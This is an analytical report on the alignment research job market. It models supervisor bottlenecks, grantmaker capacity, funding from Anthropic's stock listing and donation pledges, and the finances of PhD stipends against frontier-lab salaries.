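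In the previous section's worked example, 430 people were good enough to make a MATS mentor group's ranked list. If 430 such people start looking for jobs every year and those who don't find one keep looking, the queue of job seekers grows as follows.

| Year | Senior researchers | Junior posts | Junior posts that open | Capable newcomers still looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 300 | – | – |
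| 1 | 120 | 360 | 90 | 340 |
| 2 | 144 | 432 | 108 | 662 |
| 3 | 173 | 518 | 130 | 962 |

Even though the field grows by 20 per cent a year, the queue nearly triples between the first year and the third. If arrivals stayed constant at 430 a year, openings would not outnumber newcomers until the tenth year.

Suppose also that employers have the money for 150 senior researchers at the end of the first year but can find only 120. They then have 30 senior vacancies while 340 capable newcomers are looking for work. The newcomers can't fill the senior posts because they need supervision themselves. Employers can't hire more of them as juniors either, because every senior researcher already supervises three.

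Filling the senior vacancies would also create junior jobs. If 30 experienced researchers arrived from another field and could start supervising at once, they would fill those vacancies and make room for another 90 juniors, doubling that year's junior openings from 90 to 180. An extra 30 junior applicants would leave the number of openings at 90 and only lengthen the queue.

The results depend heavily on the inputs, which are invented. If each senior can supervise two juniors rather than three, the number of junior openings in the first year falls from 90 to 40. If 20 per cent of seniors leave each year instead of 10 per cent, it falls from 90 to 60. With p at 10 per cent, a junior takes ten years on average to become senior. If that fell to five years, 210 junior posts would open in the first year. The first input to establish for any serious use of the model is how long a typical alignment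 researcher takes to become a competent supervisor, since a young field may well promote people in much less than ten years.

The growth rate of 20 per cent is close to the 21 per cent at which the technical headcount has been growing, but many other combinations of inputs would produce the same rate. The model also assumes that no juniors leave and that everyone promoted is immediately as good a supervisor as the rest. When a junior leaves, a post opens but the field loses a possible supervisor, and a weak supervisor may take on three juniors and train none of them well.

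Many fellowship mentors come from the same group of senior people who supervise junior staff. A researcher who spends a day a week on two fellows has less time for junior colleagues. Training programmes can therefore lengthen the queue for jobs for a while, both by producing more candidates and by taking up supervision time needed to employ them. Whether they shorten it in the long run depends on how many fellows go on to supervise others.

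### AI tools and the demand for juniors

The model holds k fixed, but AI tools could change it, and employers mostly expect the change to be bad for beginners. Some frontier lab teams told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with AI agents now writing entire software features. Senior engineers got more out of these agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted what the agents produced and somebody later had to rewrite it.

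When interviewed, technical employers still strongly preferred what MATS Research calls iterators, people who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of research. But they expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought that connectors, who come up with new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years. They also wanted more amplifiers, who manage projects and help other researchers get things done.

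METR's tests fit this expectation fairly well. In its May 2026 risk report, METR found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so agents can probably do more now. But they first became able to do work that is easy to specify and check, which a supervisor would normally give to a beginner.

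If senior researchers give such work to AI agents instead of people, k falls. With k at 1 and the other inputs unchanged, 100 seniors support 100 junior posts. Each year ten juniors are promoted and ten seniors leave, so the field stops growing and only ten junior posts open. The field would produce few new seniors just when employers expect to want more of them, so the surplus of beginners and the shortage of supervisors would both get worse.

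This need not happen. AI tools might help a senior researcher check more people's work, which would raise k, and might help beginners learn faster, which would raise p. If agents do enough of the research, employers may not need to replace the seniors who leave. The interviewees leaned towards expecting fewer junior jobs, but their record as forecasters is unknown. When a commenter asked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 report had held up, MATS Research replied that it had not formally checked but that they seemed right in direction. The same commenter worried that newcomers might prepare for connector and amplifier jobs that never appear.

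### Could new organisations create supervisors?

Hobbhahn accepted in 2023 that mentors were scarce but thought this was a reason to start more organisations. He argued that every senior researcher was once a junior, and that many fairly junior people could already supervise others because they had managed teams elsewhere or had good research instincts. They could not learn to lead in organisations that never gave them a team. He also argued that a new group could start without a brilliant research plan and spend a year repeating or extending other people's work while its members improved.

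He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, including salaries, computing and office costs. Even if more than half of the new organisations failed, he thought the loss would be small, because most of their members would otherwise have done no safety research. In the model's terms, he wanted to raise p by letting people become supervisors earlier.

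Founding a new organisation doesn't add senior researchers to the field. If its founder previously supervised three juniors at a nonprofit and now spends half the week on fundraising and recruitment, the field has lost supervision capacity. If the founders are juniors themselves, they may learn to supervise by making mistakes that set back the people they hire. Hobbhahn also pointed out that the people most qualified to lead research usually go to the big labs, where they have good colleagues, computing power and high salaries. It will be hard to lure them away with a grant for a small new group.

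The effect of a new organisation on supervision capacity depends on who founds it. Someone who leaves a lab job with no juniors to start a team of five adds capacity almost immediately. So does an experienced research manager from outside AI safety, if that person can learn the subject quickly. A senior researcher who leaves an organisation full of juniors probably reduces capacity for a year or two. Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for people who have management experience but no chance to use it, and weaker for moving existing supervisors around.

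The 38 leaders surveyed also put chiefs of staff among the hardest people to hire. Two years earlier, Hobbhahn had found plenty of good candidates for operations jobs at Apollo Research, although he had worried before starting it that he would struggle to find them. Barnes thought the missing skill was probably the ability to build organisations. Every new organisation needs somebody with that skill, and if it can't hire one, the work falls to the founder, who was supposed to be supervising research.

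## Testing whether money is the limit

We can test whether money limits the number of employed alignment researchers by asking how many more would have jobs a year after funders received extra money. Before anyone gets a job, someone at a foundation has to find or receive a proposal, judge it and approve a grant. The organisation that wins the grant then has to hire and supervise people who can do the work. If any of these steps is already at full capacity, the extra money will go unspent. The one-year limit matters because money can eventually remove most obstacles. Over five years, a foundation could hire more staff and a nonprofit could train more supervisors.

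The test applies mainly to nonprofits, universities and independent researchers. Frontier labs don't depend on grants, and a lack of cash is unlikely to limit their hiring. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's securities filing, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The number of alignment researchers it employs therefore depends on its priorities and on whom it can find.

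### Why a high rejection rate does not settle the matter

Suppose a foundation gets 100 applications and funds ten. It may have run out of money, its staff may have had time to examine only ten properly, or only ten may have been good enough. The rejection rate is 90 per cent in all three cases, but a bigger budget would create jobs only if the foundation had run out of money.

Grantmakers reject some proposals because they lack staff time. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes Hazell's two and a half years of making grants in AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected, or wait longer than they should have, mostly because the team was too small to evaluate them.

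A good organisation's shortage of money doesn't show that its funders are short too. Muehlhauser was recruiting for Coefficient Giving in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) when a commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He declined to discuss particular groups but explained why Coefficient Giving might leave such a gap. The organisation may want other donors so that it depends less on one. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for staff to review its renewal. Or it may have useful ways to spend more money, but none useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

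That last reason is partly a shortage of money. A foundation sets its standard by comparing a grant with other uses of the same money, now or later. If it became much richer, it could lower the standard and fund some of the projects it now rejects. So extra money can lead a funder to create more jobs even if it already has billions and turns down useful work.

### The reversal of 2023

Money seems to have been the limit for at least part of the field in 2023. For several years, grantmakers had mostly told John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, that they lacked people and projects worth funding. In July he reported that this had reversed within a month or two and that grantmakers were now short of money. He was relying largely on word of mouth, but he cited Lightspeed Grants, which had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund,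 which could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make.

Someone from the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed that it could use more money, and so did a leader of the alignment nonprofit FAR. The FAR leader would still rather hire a strong candidate than have that person take a well-paid job and donate, but thought the two options were getting closer in value.

Another commenter attributed the tight funding to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. FTX had given money away freely, which encouraged people to start projects and join the field. After the collapse, some grants FTX had promised never arrived, and some recipients were afraid to spend what they had in case they had to return it. The remaining funders had more applicants.

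But staff at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had told a conference attendee that their problem was a lack of qualified people to hand out the money. A sceptic replied that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its standard for grants after the collapse because there was less money around.

Both accounts could be right, because conditions differed between funders. One commenter calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. A small grant can take about as much work to assess as a large one, so an established organisation might find it easier to get $1 million than an unknown individual would to get $10,000. In 2023, more money would probably have created jobs fairly quickly for individuals and small projects, but it is less clear that it would have for established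 nonprofits.

When someone in the discussion proposed public funding, Wentworth said he would rather the field had no funding at all. Asked about a hypothetical $100 billion a year, he predicted that people with useless projects labelled as alignment would soon make up over 90 per cent of the field. They would then set the standards for good work, and later grants would follow those standards. He argued that cancer research has also attracted plenty of wasteful spending, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, whereas alignment has no equally good check.

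Wentworth's critics pointed out that machine learning progresses well despite being a huge field that gets much of its money from governments. One credited France's success in pure mathematics to its many secure, publicly funded posts. These arguments are stronger for alignment research that can be tested with experiments than for theory about systems nobody has built, and he thought the most dangerous problems were the ones that are hard to test.

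His fear matters more for safety than for pay. Someone paid to do useless research still has a job, and their employer still competes with others for staff. A large amount of badly spent money could therefore end a surplus of researchers without making AI any safer.

### What each source spends

Philanthropic spending is now far larger than it was during the squeeze. Hazell estimates that AI safety grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. Muehlhauser expects Coefficient Giving to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from its main funding partner, Good Ventures, and to advise dozens of other donors. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety. If those estimates are right, the total for 2026 is between $1 billion and $2 billion.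 Open Philanthropy spent a little over $70 million on AI safety in 2022, although that figure may not cover quite the same kinds of grant as the 2026 estimates.

Only part of the $1 billion pays for research. Coefficient Giving's AI teams also fund policy work, information security, communications, training programmes and the creation of new organisations. Dividing the whole sum by a researcher's salary would therefore greatly overestimate the number of research jobs it could fund.

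Other foundations that fund AI safety include Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, Astralis Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They matter more than their size suggests because, according to Żurek, Coefficient Giving doesn't fund some broad groups of projects. An alignment researcher with such a project could be short of money even when the field as a whole has plenty.

Some of the largest sums in the news are for purposes other than alignment. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes a plan by ten foundations to spend $500 million over five years, with democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security as priorities. Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г* reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.5 million in 2024, and that its largest single gift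 was $1 million to a fund for AI safety. The nonprofit has since acquired a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion and promised $25 billion for health and for dealing with effects of AI such as job losses. The announcement does not set aside any particular amount for alignment.

Governments fund their own institutes and university grants. No public total of this spending for 2025 or 2026 seems to separate alignment from other AI research.

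The frontier labs' safety budgets are also hard to establish, so the best option is to multiply the number of staff by the cost of each. The September 2025 headcount listed 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If each cost $1 million a year in pay, shares, taxes and computing, which is only a guess, the three labs together spent $85 million a year. The true figure could be several times higher, because the headcount probably missed people and because experiments on the largest models can use a lot of computing.

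| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Where the posts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Probably over half of all philanthropy | About $1 billion for all AI grants | Mostly outside the labs |
| All philanthropy, including Coefficient Giving | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Between $1 billion and $2 billion | Mostly outside the labs |
| Governments | No total | No total | Government institutes and universities |
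| Frontier labs' own budgets | $85 million if 85 staff cost $1 million each | Higher if teams have grown | Inside the labs |

The total of these rows overstates the money available for independent research. If Google DeepMind doubles its safety budget, for example, a nonprofit in London gets none of the increase and may lose staff to DeepMind.

### The people who distribute the money

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. Including senior managers, advisers and people in related roles would bring the number to perhaps 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

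Muehlhauser says a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million. If it hires one fewer grantmaker, he says, that money will usually sit in an account for another year.

Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and Hazell was encouraging people to enter his profession, so both had a motive to stress the shortage. But Coefficient Giving has behaved as if the shortage were real. It closed a programme that invited proposals, partly to free its staff for other work, and it routinely hires fewer grantmakers than it planned. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that other major funders also say staff capacity limits their giving, and estimates that the field needs dozens more grantmakers.

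Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for a gap in the field, designs an organisation to fill it, finds a founder and helps that person start. This takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or judging an application. Hazell also spent about a third of his time on non-grant work, such as advising organisations and writing internal memos.

One commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage could be so severe. The commenter estimated that the field had about 1,400 people and about 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has about ten people, each grantmaker would have fewer than three organisations to look after. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the comparison should include everyone who could work in AI safety if they had funding, because much of a grantmaker's job is bringing new people in.

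That reply explains why funding new organisations takes so long, but not why an established nonprofit should wait for money to add a few jobs. The commenter who had named five organisations raised the same problem. He had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where recruits investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups they think are good and underfunded, and he asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same. Muehlhauser answered that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, that Coefficient Giving already supports many of the same groups, and that it sometimes has private information that makes it more doubtful about a group.

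The shortage of grantmakers therefore depends partly on how carefully funders want to investigate. They could spend faster if they accepted more mistakes, and another commenter had the impression that they were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier. *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests saving time by having specialists work out what the field needs and design the projects. Applicants currently do both and also put themselves forward to run the project, so a grantmaker has to judge all of this at once. With specialists, the grantmaker would only need to decide whether the applicant could carry out the plan.

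Funders can also hire. Żurek reports that Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. Muehlhauser says some generalist jobs suit people straight out of university, but that Coefficient Giving can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Limited supervision therefore holds back funders as well as research organisations.

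### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. The Associated Press puts the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, more than a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI grants this year.

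Anthropic also matches its employees' donations with non-voting shares. Staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024 get one matching share for each share they donate, according to the securities filing quoted in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). For longer-serving staff, the company gives three shares for each one donated, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. According to the filing, Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion, with a match of about $53 billion.

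Anthropic employees have already given some of the shares to charity. Protos found in the filing that the company recorded a $2 billion expense to match the gifts they made in August. If the company matched every gift one for one, employees gave about $2 billion and charities received $4 billion. If it matched them three for one, employees gave about $0.7 billion and charities received $2.7 billion. Either way, that month's gifts were worth more than twice Coefficient Giving's AI grants for all of 2026.

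But this money can go to any charitable cause, and some of it may not reach working charities for years. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later. The Associated Press found that charities helping poor households and wild animals were also preparing for donations. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety research, but nobody gave an amount.

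Anthropic has separately set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $80 billion at a price of $95 a share. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* adds that the fund may support nonprofits or make payments to communities that lose work to automation, but cannot pay for lobbying or political contributions. This purpose is broad enough to include safety research, but the fund could also spend its money on many other things.

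Most of the wealth will also take time to become available. Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that they must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many employees must do so 60 days ahead. The Associated Press reports that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders must wait longer, as they cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). This takes their main pledge past the test's one-year limit.

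The founders' pledge is not legally binding and includes no set amount for safety research. Its value also depends on the share price. At $83 a share, $112 billion is about 1.35 billion shares, so a $10 fall in the price would reduce the pledge's value by about $13.5 billion.

Suppose the founders eventually gave away 5 per cent of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety. That would be $560 million a year, more than half of Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2026. Both shares are invented, but they show that a small part of the pledge could change the field's finances. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that no philanthropic field this young, with so little capacity to absorb money, has successfully handled so large an influx.

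More donors would make nonprofits less dependent on Coefficient Giving but could make them more dependent on Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple have moved their stake into a nonprofit. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply, the company might hire fewer people, and several of the donors behind independent research would become poorer. Nonprofits could then stop hiring just as alignment researchers were losing jobs at Anthropic.

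### Turning a budget into posts

The number of jobs a budget can support depends on the cost per researcher, which is much more than salary. Suppose a nonprofit pays a researcher $250,000 and spends another $50,000 on taxes and benefits, $100,000 on computing, and $100,000 on the office and management. Each job then costs $500,000, so dividing the budget by salary alone would give twice as many jobs as the money can support.

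Let B be the yearly budget for AI safety grants, r the share that pays for technical researchers, and c the yearly cost per researcher. If money is the only limit, the budget supports rB/c jobs. For example, a budget of $1 billion, with 30 per cent going to technical researchers at $500,000 each, would support 600 jobs.

The 30 per cent share is an assumption, but the number of posts it implies is close to the number of people who already do this work. The 2025 headcount included about 535 technical staff outside the three labs, and growth of 21 per cent would bring that to about 650 in 2026. Some of them work for governments or companies that don't need grants, so the true research share may be lower. A share of 60 per cent would imply 1,200 posts, about twice as many as seem to exist.

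Grantmakers' time adds a second limit. If there are G grantmakers and each can direct m dollars a year, they can distribute at most Gm, however much money donors provide. The number of posts is then

posts = r × min(B, Gm) / c,

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. Hazell's range has a midpoint of 45 grantmakers. At Muehlhauser's lower figure of $30 million each, they could distribute $1.35 billion a year.

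| Yearly budget | Posts if money is the only limit | Posts with 45 grantmakers | Posts with 90 grantmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| $2 billion | 1,200 | 810 | 1,200 |
| $5 billion | 3,000 | 810 | 1,620 |

With a budget of $1 billion, money still limits the number of posts, and another $100 million would pay for 60 more. Above $1.35 billion, extra money adds no posts until funders hire more grantmakers. Each new grantmaker then makes room for 18 posts, because 30 per cent of the $30 million they handle is $9 million, or $500,000 per post. Raising the budget from $2 billion to $5 billion without hiring any grantmakers would only increase the unspent balance from $650 million to $3.65 billion.

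The result depends most on m, which is also the least certain number in the calculation. If 45 people are working at full capacity to distribute $1 billion, m is only about $22 million and additional money creates no posts. If each could direct $100 million, they could distribute $4.5 billion, enough for 2,700 posts. Grantmakers can move money quickly when they enlarge organisations they already know, but much more slowly when they have to find a founder and build a new organisation. A donor who wants more researchers employed within a year should therefore look first for existing groups that have room to hire, or pay for more grantmakers.

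A funded post can stay empty if the employer, like METR, cannot find suitable people or has nobody to supervise them. Suppose the budget rises from $1 billion to $2 billion and 45 grantmakers approve 210 additional posts, but the funded organisations can find and supervise only 80 new people. The other 130 posts would remain vacant and $65 million would go unspent.

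## Comparing PhD stipends with industry salaries

A doctoral student in computer science may live on about $50,000 a year, while a frontier lab offers an experienced researcher at least six times as much. Even if the field does have too many beginners and too few experienced people, this gap is poor evidence of it, because a university and a company pay for different things.

American universities quote stipends by the month, quarter or year. Stanford University's *2026-27 Minimum Assistantship Salary Table* (2026) sets a minimum of $14,615.40 a quarter for a half-time research assistant, or about $58,500 for all four quarters. The University of California's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* has six steps, and the highest pays about 40 per cent more than the lowest. MIT pays doctoral students on fellowships $52,764 a year, up 3 per cent from the previous year's figure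 in its *FAQ*. Georgia Tech's minimum is only $2,291 a month, but it applies to anyone who works at least a third of full time. In Britain, most universities follow the minimum set by the national funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* (2026) lists the latest rates.

Among the company listings, OpenAI's *Research Scientist, PhD* (2026) gives the closest thing to a starting salary for someone with a new doctorate. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* are for safety researchers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes another safety job, a much-discussed one on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

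| Post | 2025 | 2026 | Left out of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student, Georgia Tech, minimum | – | $27,492 | Tuition |
| Doctoral student, University of California | $35,948–$52,212 | $38,088–$53,760 | Tuition |
| Doctoral student, MIT | $51,226 | $52,764 | Tuition |
| Doctoral student, Stanford University, minimum | – | $58,462 | Tuition |
| Doctoral student, UK minimum | £20,780 | £21,805 | Tuition |
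| Doctoral student, London minimum | £22,780 | £23,805 | Tuition |
| Fellow, Anthropic, four months | – | $3,850 a week | Computing |
| Technical staff, METR | – | $285,548–$503,116 | Benefits |
| Research scientist with a doctorate, OpenAI | – | $250,000–$380,000 | Shares, any bonus |
| Safety researcher, OpenAI | $310,000–$460,000 | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares, any bonus |
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic | – | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |

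The company figures cover only salaries. OpenAI and Anthropic also give employees shares, which makes total compensation higher, but their job adverts don't list the number or value of those shares. METR can't offer shares, so the gap between its total compensation and theirs is larger than the gap in salaries.

The $445,000 in the IBTimes UK headline about the OpenAI post is the top of the salary range. That is 8.4 times MIT's stipend, and the bottom of the range is 5.6 times the stipend. Few students could choose between the stipend and the job anyway. OpenAI looks for at least four years' experience in research engineering and two in AI safety for its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role, a safety post with the same salary range.

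IBTimes UK also predicted that the $445,000 would pressure competitors, and mentioned Anthropic's $3,850-a-week fellowship. But fellows are trainees, and Anthropic's permanent alignment staff could already earn more than $445,000.

Comparing the top of one salary range with the average of another can mislead in the same way. A job-board copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) lists a median salary of $300,000 for research engineers, based on 89 disclosed salaries. The top of Anthropic's alignment range is 67 per cent above that median, but the bottom is only 17 per cent above it.

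Pay also varies by location. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000 in February. At $1.30 to the pound, that is $325,000 to $351,000, so the top of the London range is about equal to the bottom of the San Francisco range. Timing may explain some of the gap, because an earlier version of the San Francisco advert offered only $315,000 to $340,000 in January.

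### Smith's calculation

In 2023 Ben Smith argued that incentives push AI researchers towards capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and away from alignment. He compared graduate school on a $35,000 stipend with an entry-level software job at $123,000, the 25th percentile of software engineers' pay. Someone who chose graduate school would give up $88,000 a year, or $440,000 over five years.

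Smith then asked how much this person would pay to reduce their own risk of being killed by AI. Economists can estimate the value people place on their own lives from what they will pay to avoid small risks of death. Smith used $6.5 million for this value, the middle of a $5 million to $8 million range. He assumed a researcher had a 5 per cent chance of success, and success would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 per cent. The work would then be worth 5% × 5% × $6.5 million = $16,250 to the researcher, far less than $440,000.

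AI researchers earn more than most people and can pay more for safety, so he suggested multiplying the value of their own lives by five, which raises the $16,250 to $81,250. He also adjusted the original $16,250 for how much researchers care about others. If a researcher cares about 150 people, each a tenth as much as themselves, it becomes $243,750.

If the fivefold increase applies only to the researcher's own life, the total is $81,250 + $243,750 = $325,000, which is still too little to justify the lost income. If it also applies to the other 150 people, their lives alone are worth about $1.2 million to the researcher, which is enough. Smith thought that saving humanity might be enough of a motive but was far from certain. By his estimate, someone who cared equally about all eight billion people would value the same work at $400 trillion, so the answer depends almost entirely on how much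 a researcher cares about strangers.

The two 5 per cent figures are harder to defend. Smith put the total risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Cutting that by a twentieth would bring it to 19 per cent and make the work worth only $3,250. The $16,250 figure requires success to lower the risk by five percentage points, to 15 per cent.

The average researcher also can't do that much good. A 5 per cent chance of removing five percentage points of risk is an expected reduction of a quarter of a point. If all 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount contributed that much, they would remove 275 points, but the total risk is only 20 points. Even if the field eliminated the risk entirely, the average contribution would be about 0.018 points, worth roughly $1,200 to the researcher, or $18,000 after Smith's adjustment for 150 other people. An exceptional researcher might contribute far more, but a typical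 applicant has no reason to assume they will.

The $440,000 has a different problem because it measures the cost of a doctorate, not the cost of choosing alignment. A doctoral student who spends five years making models more capable gives up the same income. Smith also stopped counting at graduation, when a doctorate might begin to raise earnings.

### When a doctorate pays for itself

Replacing Smith's $35,000 with MIT's current stipend lowers the five-year cost from $440,000 to about $351,000, while using Georgia Tech's minimum raises it to about $478,000. But the software salary should be updated too, since it dates from 2023. If the software job now pays $150,000, an MIT student gives up $97,236 a year, or about $486,000 over five years.

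Money received later is worth less than money received now, because the earlier money can be invested. With a discount rate r, one dollar at the end of each year for n years is worth

A(n) = (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

today. At 5 per cent after inflation, A(5) is about 4.33, so the doctorate costs $97,236 × 4.33, or about $421,000 in today's money.

Suppose the same person would earn $200,000 in software after those five years of experience. To recover the cost over m years of work after graduation, a doctorate has to add

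extra pay per year = $421,000 / (A(5 + m) − A(5)).

| Years of work after the doctorate | Extra pay needed each year | Salary needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $124,000 | $324,000 |
| 10 | $70,000 | $270,000 |
| 30 | $35,000 | $235,000 |

For a student who expects AI to take over most research within a decade, one of the first two rows applies. Using a discount rate of 10 per cent raises the extra pay needed over ten years from $70,000 to $97,000.

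In the first case, the graduate works at a frontier lab for ten years. The midpoint of the salary range in OpenAI's advert for scientists with doctorates is $315,000, which is $115,000 more than the software job would pay by then. At that salary, the doctorate leaves the graduate about $275,000 better off in today's money, but at the bottom of the range, $250,000, it leaves them $118,000 worse off.

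In the second case, the graduate doesn't get a lab job. Someone who returns to software at $200,000 never recovers the $421,000. Someone who takes a nonprofit research post at an assumed $150,000 earns $50,000 a year less than in software and is about $723,000 behind after ten years. If that person first spends two years as a postdoctoral researcher at an assumed $70,000, the loss grows by $117,000. Some nonprofits pay more, and a graduate earning the bottom of METR's range would come out nearly $100,000 ahead.

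| Outcome | Salary after the doctorate | Gain or loss over ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, middle of the range | $315,000 | +$275,000 |
| Frontier lab, bottom of the range | $250,000 | −$118,000 |
| Return to software | $200,000 | −$421,000 |
| Nonprofit research | $150,000 | −$723,000 |

A student has to weigh all four rows by their probability, because the top two cover only people who reached a lab. If the possible outcomes are a lab job at $315,000 and a return to software, the doctorate breaks even when the chance of the lab job is 61 per cent. If the other outcome is the $150,000 nonprofit job instead of software, the chance of the lab job has to be 72 per cent.

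These figures also treat the whole difference between lab and software pay as a return on the doctorate, which probably overstates its value. Anthropic's alignment post requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and the company says that candidates need no formal credentials. If the software engineer could have joined the lab after five years without a doctorate, the degree would add nothing to later pay, and the engineer would never recover its cost. The doctorate is financially worthwhile only for people it helps to get jobs they couldn't otherwise get.

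The assumption about shares could change the result more than any other. If a lab added shares worth $100,000 a year to the $250,000 salary and the software employer added none, a loss of $118,000 would become a gain of $487,000. But an employee may have to wait years to sell the shares, and their price may fall in the meantime.

Tax makes little difference in a simple example. If the student pays 10 per cent of the stipend in tax, the software engineer pays 30 per cent of the salary, and the government takes 40 per cent of any extra pay after graduation, the cost of the doctorate falls from $421,000 to $249,000, but the graduate keeps only 60 cents of each extra dollar earned later. The extra pay needed over ten years is about $69,000, compared with $70,000 before tax. Both sides of the comparison should be taken after tax, though. In Britain the stipend is tax-free, so a student on £21,805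 has about as much to spend as an employee on £25,400.

A fellowship is a much cheaper way to get research training, although few applicants get in. Anthropic pays its fellows about $67,000 over four months, while the $150,000 software job would pay $50,000. It also gives them around $15,000 a month for computing. More than 40 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time offers from the company, and those who get no offer have lost little or no income.

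### Why a low stipend is weak evidence of a surplus

Doctoral students receive supervised training, a degree and usually free tuition in addition to their stipends. UKRI, for example, pays a student's university a fee of £5,238 on top of the £21,805 stipend, according to Times Higher Education. MIT covers the $5,148 annual cost of health insurance for graduate students with full-year research appointments.

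Graduates can take their skills to any employer, so a university that pays for their training gets only part of the benefit. Students therefore bear some of the cost by accepting less money while they learn, and they may accept even less if they expect high salaries afterwards. This means stipends could be low whether there is a shortage or a surplus of trained researchers.

Stipends also respond slowly, if at all, to the number of people who want to study alignment. Stanford University sets one minimum stipend for research assistants in all its schools, so the minimum is the same for students of AI and medieval history. If twice as many people applied to study alignment, Stanford would reject more of them, but it would have no particular reason to cut the stipend.

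In Britain, UKRI used a different benchmark when it raised its PhD stipend by 8 per cent in 2025. It wanted students to have at least as much as a worker takes home on the national living wage, according to Times Higher Education's *Record rise in UKRI PhD stipend hailed as 'major win'*. After inflation, the rise was the largest since 2003. The University of Glasgow's *UKRI Fee and Stipend Levels* notes that other funders often use the UKRI minimum as a guide, so UKRI's decisions also affect many students it doesn't fund. The University of St Andrews' *Stipend rate for postgraduate research students* describes a separate rate for students the university funds itself. A review group raised that rate by 3.5 per cent to £20,467 for 2026–27, which is £1,338 below UKRI's.

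Union bargaining and public budgets can affect PhD stipends in the United States. MIT negotiates the pay of research and teaching assistants with a graduate student union. Students on fellowships are outside the union's bargaining unit, so MIT could announce their 3 per cent rise before those talks finished. *AY2027 Stipend Levels* attributes the pressure on MIT's finances to a higher federal tax on the university's endowment and a large cut in federal research funding. If those pressures held down the stipend, they did so for biologists as much as for alignment researchers.

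Anthropic's fellowship has dozens of applicants for every place but pays at a rate of $200,200 a year, nearly four times MIT's stipend. Anthropic wants people who could take well-paid jobs elsewhere and has the money to attract them. Having many applicants therefore doesn't necessarily keep a stipend low, and MIT's may be low for other reasons.

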